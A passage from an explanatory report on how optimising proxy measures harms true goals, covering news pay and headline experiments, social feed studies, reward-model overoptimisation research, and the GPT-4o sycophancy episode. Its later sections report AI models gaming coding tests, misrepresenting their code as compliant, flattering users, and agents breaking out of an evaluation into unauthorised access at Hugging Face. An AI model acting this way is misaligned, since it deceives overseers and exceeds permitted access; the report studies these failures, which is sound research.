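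The writers on the new contract put more time into their articles, and views per article tripled. They published 74% fewer articles a day than the other group, but Balbuzanov and colleagues estimate that their daily views rose by 107%. These figures are separate estimates and can't be multiplied together, since tripling the views on about a quarter of the articles would reduce total traffic. The writers' total earnings fell by 49%, and the outlet's profits rose.

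The share of articles about politics also rose by 33 percentage points, while the share about local matters fell by 19. Headlines contained 17% fewer positive words, and the articles became more negative. The outlet's founders had wanted to provide good local news and encourage people to take part in civic life, so the drop in local coverage worked against their own goals.

Writers in both groups could see how many views their articles got, so the change in what people wrote came from being paid for views rather than from seeing them. This comparison is close to a direct test of Strathern's sentence about measures that become targets. It does not test what happens when an optimiser can search more widely, because both groups had the same tools.

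The timing probably affected the results. Kenya held a presidential election in August 2017 and another in October after its Supreme Court annulled the first, and the outlet's traffic was unusually high during this period. In a quieter year, the same contract might have pushed writers towards sport or celebrities instead of politics.

### Headline tests

A live count shows an editor how a headline is doing, but not how a different one would have done. Upworthy, a website that began in 2012 and became famous for clickbait, compared headlines by showing different ones for the same story to randomly chosen readers. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story and then tested the most promising.

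Journalists had long suspected that bad news sells, as in the saying "if it bleeds, it leads". Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues tested this in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), using an archive of 22,743 Upworthy trials with about 105,000 versions of stories and 5.7 million clicks. Their main analysis covered the 12,448 trials that met criteria they had set in advance, which averaged just over four headlines each.

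In relative terms, each additional negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or about three extra clicks per 10,000 times the headline appeared.

Other differences between headlines mattered much more. In one trial, four headlines for a story about marijuana had click rates between 0.58% and 0.94%, and the winner did 29% better than the average of the four. Some of that lead was probably luck, as is usual for a top scorer. But the small effect of negative words could still add up, because a newsroom that always kept the winning headline would slowly drift towards negative wording, even if nobody there wanted gloomier news. Upworthy had not drifted far, since its headlines contained slightly more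 positive words than negative ones.

All the headlines in a trial led to the same story, so a headline that won more clicks raised the proxy without improving the journalism. That need not be harmful, because a gloomy headline can bring more people to an article worth reading. The trials recorded clicks but not whether readers were glad they had clicked. Robertson and colleagues found that click rates were lower for stories published later in Upworthy's life, and infer that its headlines worked best while the style was new. Readers may have learned to distrust the headlines, but the site's audience could also have changed.

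### Adding an editorial value to a recommender

Even a well-tested front page shows everyone the same stories, whereas a recommender system can choose different ones for each reader. In *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (2020) studied the recommender system at *Het Financieele Dagblad*, a Dutch financial newspaper. Every night the system learned from the past seven days of clicks, and it ranked recent articles by how likely each reader was to click on them.

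In a first study of 115 readers, optimising for clicks did not narrow what people read. Each reader's top five recommendations covered only 12% of the day's articles, while the list that editors highlighted on the front page covered 30%. But recommendations differed between readers and together covered 77%. The share of articles that at least one of these readers opened rose from 76% in July to 82% in August, after the system's launch, and individual readers read articles from more sections and authors. The study had no control group, so differences in the news between the two months may explain some of the change.

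Lu and colleagues then tried adding an editorial value to the objective. The newspaper's journalists and developers had agreed that recommendations should be fresh and timely. Lu and colleagues measured this as *dynamism*, the proportion of a list that changes from one update to the next. In a trial from 25 November to 4 December 2019, they randomly assigned 1,108 long-term readers to either the usual recommendations or a version that weighted predicted interest and freshness equally.

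Dynamism rose from 0.946 to 0.980 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy, which is higher when the articles a reader clicks on are near the top of the list, fell slightly in two of the three places where the website showed recommendations and rose slightly in the third. None of these differences was statistically significant. Lu and colleagues conclude that they steered people towards more dynamic reading without losing accuracy, but they measured dynamism in the lists readers saw, not in what readers went on to read.

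The trial was also an easy test, because readers of financial news probably prefer fresh articles anyway. The two parts of the objective therefore hardly competed, and the usual list was already close to the maximum for dynamism. The formula for freshness made the test easier still, because by the middle of the trial it gave today's news almost no advantage over yesterday's. Each article scored 1 − 1/(1 + log(1 + *h*)), where *h* is the number of hours from the start of the trial to the article's publication. With natural logarithms, an article published at the start scored 0 and one published a day later scored 0.76, but articles published after four and five days scored 0.82 and 0.83.

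The trial suggests that a newspaper gives up little when it adds a value that readers' clicks already favour. In the Kenyan experiment, local news was a harder case because writers gained views by dropping it.

### Feeds that learn from every reaction

Social media companies can search through far more content than a newspaper can, because millions of people supply the posts. They also learn from much more than clicks. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post, repost it or linger on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

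Facebook had tried to choose better signals five years earlier. In January 2018 it announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges between people rather than passive reading and watching. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, from leaked internal documents, that a like counted for one point, a reshare five and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how the people were connected. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage and sensationalism to suit the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%.

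Adding more measures to an objective does little good if they all share the same flaw. Facebook's new objective had several parts, but each measured a form of engagement. An angry argument could score as highly as a friendly conversation, and no part of the score measured whether either left people better off.

YouTube's switch to watch time in 2012 had a clearer benefit, because a misleading title can win a click but can't easily keep someone watching for ten minutes. Critics later argued that YouTube's recommendations led people down "rabbit holes" towards extreme political videos. But Milli and colleagues cite later studies that found viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other websites, which suggests that many had gone looking for them. Watch time could still reward videos that people regret watching, but the popularity of extreme channels is weak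 evidence that it did.

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to separate what people choose from what an algorithm adds. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without labels showing which list each came from. The table gives the average difference in ratings between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations, which here measure how much ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

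| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The tweets the algorithm selected were angrier and more hostile, but people slightly preferred them overall. They preferred the chronological selection only for political tweets. Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for politics the company was gaining attention while giving people less of what they said they wanted.

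Milli and colleagues also built a third list for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This list was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's, mostly because it showed fewer tweets by people on the other side of politics. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The list gave people more of what they asked for, but a society might also want its members to hear from their opponents.

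Milli and colleagues removed much of this problem with a small change. When a reader wanted several tweets equally, they chose the less hostile ones instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. A real platform would choose from thousands of posts instead of 20, so it might find more polite posts from the other side.

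*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examined the same gap among American social media users aged 18 to 24. The 20 interviewees wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable posts. When the interviewees designed a feed for an imaginary person, they chose better sources and also made room for entertaining and relevant posts. Kim and colleagues interviewed only people whose behaviour differed from their stated wishes, so the interviews can't show how common the gap is. However, they turned away only four people for lacking one, which suggests it may be common.

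### How replies can mislead a feed

The gap exists partly because people react to posts for different reasons. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. Participants answered a standard questionnaire about 19 personal values, such as humility and tolerance. The researchers compared each participant's answers with the values expressed in their "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts they chose to follow, and their "For You" feed, which the algorithm selects.

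X's algorithm tended to promote posts that clashed with people's values, even though the accounts they followed mostly matched those values. People liked and reposted plenty of things they agreed with, but they often replied to posts they objected to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from the far more numerous likes. Someone who replied to say a post was wrong would see more posts like it.

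The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. In Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers attribute the difference to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to. Epstein told 404 Media that there might also be more right-wing content on X. The study was observational, so it can't show how much each explanation contributes or prove that replies caused the mismatch.

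In August 2026, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, supported the part of the study about replies, writing that the system for predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times as much weight, and Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X has published no data that would allow others to check that figure. If it is roughly right, much of the harm came from one badly chosen weight, and X could reduce that harm without making its algorithm weaker.

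Epstein and colleagues compared an algorithmic feed with a feed of followed accounts, not a smarter algorithm with a simpler one, so their study does not directly test premise 3, that stronger optimisers cause larger losses. Stanford's summary of the study, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, goes further and says that the feed drifts further from what people care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour.

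### Turning the algorithm on and off

Angry posts may annoy people without changing their politics. Academics working with Meta tested this during the 2020 US election by moving some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. The chronological feed also showed them more posts from untrustworthy sources.

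Other experiments in the same project removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds or reduced the number of posts from like-minded sources. These changes also had no detectable effect on political opinions. Together, the experiments are good evidence that engagement ranking was not rapidly polarising Facebook users in 2020, or at least that a few months without it would not reverse any polarisation it had caused.

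Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, suggest that turning off a feed algorithm may not reverse its effects. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment could test a switch in either direction.

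People who switched to the algorithm became more engaged and moved to the right on several current issues. Of those who switched, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, there was a small shift of 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed showed no comparable change.

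The accounts people followed help explain the difference. The algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists. Those who switched away from it kept the accounts they already followed, so the algorithm's earlier influence still affected what they saw in their chronological feed. This could explain the results from Facebook too, though Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves may also react differently to algorithms.

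Even so, their findings partly agree with the Meta experiments. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people supported or on how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other one. Changing sides on a political issue is an effect on society that users did not ask for, but it is not a harm in itself, and the experiment can't show whether it came from maximising engagement or from something else in X's algorithm. The loss of posts from news organisations is easier to count as a harm, at least for people who use X to follow the news.

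All of these experiments change what a few thousand people see while everyone else keeps the old feed, so publishers and politicians go on writing for the old algorithm. If Facebook's ranking led parties to write angrier posts, as its researchers found, people in both groups of an experiment would see those posts, and comparing the groups would miss much of the harm. Milli and colleagues similarly note that the people whose posts appear in their chronological list may already have learned what the algorithm rewards.

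### Did stronger optimisation cause the harm?

Publishers and platforms can now pursue attention far more effectively than a newspaper editor with circulation figures could. As that ability grew, newspapers also lost advertising income and had to compete harder for what was left. Anyone became able to publish, and readers went from a few papers to more posts than they could read. The proxy changed too, from copies sold to clicks, watch time and replies. If feeds are now worse than newspapers were, any of these changes could be the reason.

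The experiments avoid most of these problems, but few of them varied the strength of the optimiser. The Kenyan outlet, for example, changed what it paid writers for, and Upworthy changed the wording of headlines. The comparisons between algorithmic and chronological feeds are the most useful, because a chronological feed does not optimise for engagement. They show that strong optimisation can make political posts angrier and less welcome than no optimisation. But they compare only two levels of optimisation, so they can't show whether the harm grows steadily with strength, appears suddenly or is already present under weak optimisation.

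Milli and colleagues found that people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall but disliked its political ones. Perhaps optimisation improved both kinds at first, but further optimisation made the selection of political tweets worse, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where optimising an incomplete proxy is helpful at first and later harmful. Or perhaps engagement was always a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted, and even a weak algorithm would have chosen badly.

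A platform could test this by randomly assigning users a weaker or a stronger ranking algorithm and then asking them which posts they had wanted to see. Both algorithms would be trained on the same objective and choose from the same posts. Platforms already compare ranking algorithms on randomly chosen users to see which keeps people coming back, so they would mainly need to add the questions.

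## What happens as the optimiser gets stronger

Researchers have compared weaker and stronger optimisers that pursue the same objective, using simulated traffic, a video game and language models rather than news feeds. Their results partly support premise 3, that stronger optimisers cause larger losses. Pursuing a faulty objective harder often eventually worsened performance on the true goal, but a more capable system sometimes served people better than a weaker one with the same faulty objective.

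### Nine faulty proxies

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the founding experiment on this question, which used reinforcement learning to train programs in four simulated worlds. The programs drove cars on a road network, set social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, during the COVID-19 pandemic, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and flew a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*. They learned only from a faulty proxy, and Pan and colleagues then scored them on the true reward.

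The nine proxies had three kinds of fault. A proxy with a *misweighting* fault includes the right things but gives them the wrong weights. One with an *ontological* fault uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time. One with a *scope* fault covers only part of the area or period that matters. For example, a city that measures speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

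| World | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | Misweighting | Did not fall |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Misweighting | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Fell suddenly |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | Did not fall |
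| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Ontological | Fell suddenly |
| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | Did not fall |
| *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | Did not fall |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Fell without a sudden change |

Pan and colleagues varied strength mainly by changing the size of the neural network. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as the smallest, depending on the world. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, the program's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

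One of the abrupt changes happened in a task where cars join a highway from a ramp. The true goal was short commutes, and the proxy was high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger ones learned to stop their car on the ramp. If 19 highway cars drive at 30 metres per second while one car waits, the average speed is 28.5. If letting that car in slows all 20 to 27, the average drops to 27. Leaving the car on the ramp therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though its passengers never finish their commute.

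A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no reason to expect this. Pan and colleagues tried to catch such changes automatically by comparing each program's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. Each of their detectors did little better than chance on at least one task.

In the *Riverraid* case with the shooting penalty, by contrast, larger networks did better on both the proxy and the true reward. The proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score, which players normally raise by destroying enemies. The larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. Some programs, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start while the game ran on, which earned a high proxy reward without any flying.

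Some of the five failures depend on whose goal counts as the true one, though the traffic failures are less open to dispute. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, and it kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because early restrictions may be unpopular, but many people would call it good policy. The larger network for diabetes lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall. Whether the patient is better or worse off depends on whether they can afford it.

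Longer training, finer control and better information can also make an optimiser stronger, as larger networks do. In *Riverraid*, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it. Finer control over the cars' acceleration reduced the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same, so extra ability can leave people worse off without improving the score. More COVID-19 testing, which gave the program better information, had a similar but smaller effect.

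In most of the failures, the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated, so a developer who checked only the correlation would have trusted the proxy. As networks grew, the true reward fell for one of the four proxies with wrong weights and for four of the five that omitted, substituted or only partly measured a quantity. This fits the idea that leaving something out is worse than weighting it badly, but nine proxies that researchers designed to be faulty are too few to establish it.

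### Searching harder against a reward model

Language models are harder to study this way, because judging their answers usually means paying people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

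Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes *n* answers to a question and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so a larger *n* means a wider search. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself. In both cases, they used *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, to measure how far the resulting behaviour had moved from the original. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms.

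If *R* is the gain in the gold score over the original model, these formulas fitted the results:

*R*<sub>best-of-n</sub>(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

*R*<sub>RL</sub>(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

In the first formula, *α* is the initial gain per unit of distance, and *β* measures how quickly further optimisation reduces it. The second formula, for reinforcement learning, has its own values of *α* and *β*, and the reduction grows with the logarithm of the distance, so it takes longer to cancel the gain. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The gain returns to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

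The table works through the best-of-n formula with illustrative values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

| Answers searched (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and searching beyond about 150 does harm. This matches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which optimising an incomplete proxy helps at first and then does harm. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

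The damage depends on the quality of the objective as well as the strength of the search. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller *β*, so they could be optimised further before the gain peaked. In the example above, cutting *β* from 0.25 to 0.2 would move the best *n* from about 150 to about 1,400 and raise the peak gain by a quarter. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

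Gao and colleagues expected a larger language model to exploit the proxy sooner. They compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores, which shows how much the model exploited the proxy, was also nearly the same.

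This complicates premise 3 but doesn't refute it. Searching more answers or training for longer did eventually lower the gold score. The size of the model doing the searching made no difference, and Gao and colleagues infer that the larger model put no more optimisation pressure on the proxy than the smaller one. If so, a bigger model is not automatically a stronger optimiser of the proxy. But they tested only two model sizes, and they warned that their formulas might fail for models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

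### Larger models, more data and better judges

Later work found that the effect of model size depends on the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. Their reward models were language models that compared two stories and chose the better one, some immediately and others after writing out their reasoning. A larger judge model, trained on Reddit votes for stories, served as the gold standard.

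With the judge that answered at once, larger writers did better throughout. With the judge that reasoned first, the largest writer reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps. The writer half its size peaked at about 320 steps, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the 460 steps. This pattern of larger writers peaking earlier is closer to what Gao and colleagues originally expected, although they compared peaks by distance rather than training steps. The largest writer was still the best choice for a developer who knew when to stop training.

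Raychev and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge can be a worse objective. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard more often than the others. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writers trained with judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak. Similarly, one judge trained a better writer partway through its own training, at 79.2% accuracy, than it did later, at 82.3%. Developers who choose a reward model by its accuracy on ready-made examples can therefore choose the wrong one.

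The gold judge was imperfect too. In one group of highly rated stories, 94% began with the same line, which would badly serve anyone who wanted variety. The gold judge compared only two stories at a time, so it could not penalise repetition across the whole set. When a different judge compared stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from training with the judge that answered at once in only 42 of 80 cases. The advantage of training with that judge may therefore partly reflect how the gold judge rated stories.

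Another follow-up asked how much feedback people must supply before harder optimisation pays off. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the greatest possible gain grows roughly with

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation has no more information about people's preferences to draw on. For best-of-n, *K* itself grows with the logarithm of *n*, so a search through twice as many answers needs roughly twice as many comparisons to be worthwhile.

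In their experiments, the peak gold score followed √log *M* closely as the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000. √log *M* rises by only 40% over that range, although the amount of data grows 500-fold, so keeping up with a stronger optimiser takes much more feedback. The theorem limits the gain but does not predict that performance on the true goal will fall once optimisation passes the limit. The evidence for that comes from experiments such as those of Gao and colleagues.

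Optimisation can also exploit a judge without changing the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in commercial use that automatically revised its own instructions. One revision raised the share of explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

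Wahi distinguishes the behaviours an optimiser could reach from those it finds. A method that can change a model's behaviour substantially may move it in directions where the judge is accurate, while a small edit may reach a nearby weakness in the judge. This distinction may explain why network size mattered a lot on the simulated highway but little in the comparison by Gao and colleagues. On the highway, only larger networks learned that stopping the car increased the reward. The two language models seem to have been about equally good at finding the reward model's mistakes.

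### Flattery learned from users' approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company had trained the update with a faulty reward, and users soon noticed that it flattered them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

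Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on whether users gave the chatbot's answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. This signal is informative because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but people can also approve of an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted to focusing "too much on short-term feedback". Users rate an answer when they read it, before they know whether it was good advice.

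The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. It also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the metrics were good. The company has since called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release even when the metrics look good.

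The episode shows that optimising for approval can harm what approval doesn't measure, which is premise 2. It is weaker evidence for premise 3, because OpenAI changed the objective rather than the strength of the optimiser. A weaker model trained on the same rewards might have flattered people just as much, if less convincingly. How OpenAI combined its rewards also contributed to the problem, since each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

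### Coding agents and their tests

Coding agents are easier to study because their objective is often a set of automated tests, which a program can run thousands of times. The tests are a proxy for whether the software works. An agent can pass them by writing working software, but also by tampering with the tests or writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of its attempts at one collection of software tasks. On a second collection, which tests AI research skills, it did so more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one of those tasks, o3 gamed the scoring every time. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that o3 may have done this more on the second collection because it could see exactly how the scoring worked there.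 The tasks may also have been harder.

Understanding what people meant is evidently not enough to prevent a model from gaming a task. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans to game a task matched the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Ignorance could explain earlier cases of reward hacking, such as the boat that circled for bonuses, because that program had no concept of a race, but it doesn't explain o3's behaviour.

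Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made gaming easier to count with *ImpossibleBench*. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that no honest solution could pass. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so any pass meant that a model had broken the rules.

Zhong and colleagues gave models coding tasks whose tests could be passed only by gaming them. More capable models generally gamed the tests more, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did so less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. On bug fixes in real software projects where two tests contradicted each other, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. When the researchers instead changed a single expected result, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on the bug fixes but only 2.9% of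 the time on short programming puzzles.

A year later, differences between developers were much larger. In September and October 2026, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) evaluated seven models on 20 short programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the instructions. Each model attempted every task six times, sometimes under pressure or with a warning that a human auditor would review its changes.

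| Model | Attempts that gamed the tests | Of these, clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 (65%) | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 (69%) | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 (69%) | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 (86%) | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 (100%) | 0 |

In 97% of the attempts that gamed the tests, the model's written reasoning identified the conflict. The models' earlier answers about hypothetical dilemmas at work did not predict this gaming. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a dishonest shortcut in 200 answers, and neither did Kimi K3.

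These rates are harder to interpret because the task was partly ambiguous. Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the instructions, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. A model that satisfied the conflicting test and explained why, as Kimi K3 usually did, was open about a debatable choice. Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained the conflict, and about half of its reports misrepresented the code as following the instructions.

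### Do more capable models game their objectives more?

More capable models can find and use more ways of gaming an objective, but they do not, as a rule, game it more often. How often they do so depends heavily on how developers trained them and what the instructions say. Every model in the table could probably have written the few lines needed to satisfy a contradictory test, so the range from 0% to 100% reflects the models' tendencies more than their abilities.

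Most tests don't separate a model's ability to game them from its tendency to try. *ImpossibleBench* counts only successful attempts, so a model that tried to game the tests and failed would look honest. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted exploits in text-based games, models often needed several games to discover an exploit and then almost always used it again. A model too weak to discover one would have shown no gaming. Some of the rise in gaming among more capable models may therefore come from greater skill rather than a greater tendency to game.

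The opposite confusion can make weaker models look less honest than they are. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly every agent passed almost all of the visible tests, but more capable models did better on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues describe the gap between the two scores as reward hacking. Some of the gap did come from reward hacking, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised test inputs. But an agent that honestly tries to build an operating system and fails to make the parts work together would also show a large gap.

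*SpecBench* is still evidence against a simple version of premise 3, because users of the more capable models got software that worked better. But giving agents more search did not reliably close the gap, and for some agents it widened. The gap was also larger on longer tasks. Among the worst tenth of results, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the software. Developers tend to give more capable agents longer tasks, which could cancel some of the benefit of their ability.

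Researchers can isolate a model's tendency to game its reward by comparing the same model before and after training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) did this with several small models, training them first on example solutions and then by reinforcement learning in an environment that they could game. On a separate set of programming problems, the rate of gaming rose from 4% to 41% in one model. In another, it rose from 3% after the examples to 17% after reinforcement learning. Training on a flawed reward had reinforced gaming, and the models carried the habit over to new problems without having become much larger or more capable.

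The habit of gaming tasks may spread beyond programming. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models trained on seemingly harmless shortcuts can go on to deceive people or hide their intentions, and that this can survive later safety training. In November 2025, Anthropic reported such a spread in a model that had learned to game coding tasks in the company's production training. Giving a model good values first may not prevent it from learning to game tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), an open model trained to have a particular character still learned to game coding environments when it was later rewarded in them.

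But the newer Claude models suggest that developers can also reduce the tendency through training. These models still have the ability, since a model that can write good software can also write software that passes a test without solving the problem. Presumably the training rewarded different behaviour, although neither *ImpossibleBench* nor the 2026 comparison could examine how the companies trained their models.

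Telling models not to game a task has had very uneven effects. In 2025, METR told o3 to solve a task in the intended way, or not to cheat, and it still planned to game the task in most attempts. Even when METR described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to game it in 14 of 20 attempts. Stricter wording worked much better in *ImpossibleBench*. On one set of contradictory puzzles, it cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. In 2026, Ozer and Nti added a single sentence, and the gaming stopped in all 280 further attempts, across all seven models.

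The wording probably explains part of the difference. METR mainly told o3 what not to do. The sentence that worked in 2026 gave the written instructions priority over the tests, directed the models to leave the faulty test failing, and made reporting the conflict an acceptable outcome. This gave the models an honest way to succeed, which the objective had lacked. Similarly, when Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory bug fixes fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 responded much less. These results are encouraging for better-specified objectives, but the approach works only for conflicts that the developer foresees.

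As optimisers become more capable, gaming can do more damage each time, even if it happens less often. Ozer and Nti recount that in July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached the public internet while looking for ways to improve their scores. They gained unauthorised access to the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Less capable agents with the same tendency would probably not have got beyond the test environment.

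## Objectives with several parts and how to combine them

Premise 4 is that adding the missing values to an objective reduces the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender system fits this premise, since each value the designers added left people better off in the end. But in that example the four values mattered equally, the objective measured each one exactly, and adding them up was the right way to combine them. Real designers have to decide how much of one value to give up for another, and different rules for doing so can lead to different choices from the same scores.

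### Five rules, three articles

Suppose a news site must choose which of three articles to put first. Its editors score each article out of ten for reliability and for appeal to readers. Article A, a report on pensions, scores 9 for reliability and 3 for appeal. Article B, about a local court case, scores 6 and 5. Article C, about celebrity gossip, scores 3 and 10.

| Aggregation rule | How it works | Ranking |
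|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Multiply each score by a weight and add. With both weights at 1, the totals are 12, 11 and 13. | C, A, B |
| Constraint | Reject articles below 5 for reliability, then rank the rest by appeal. | B, A (C rejected) |
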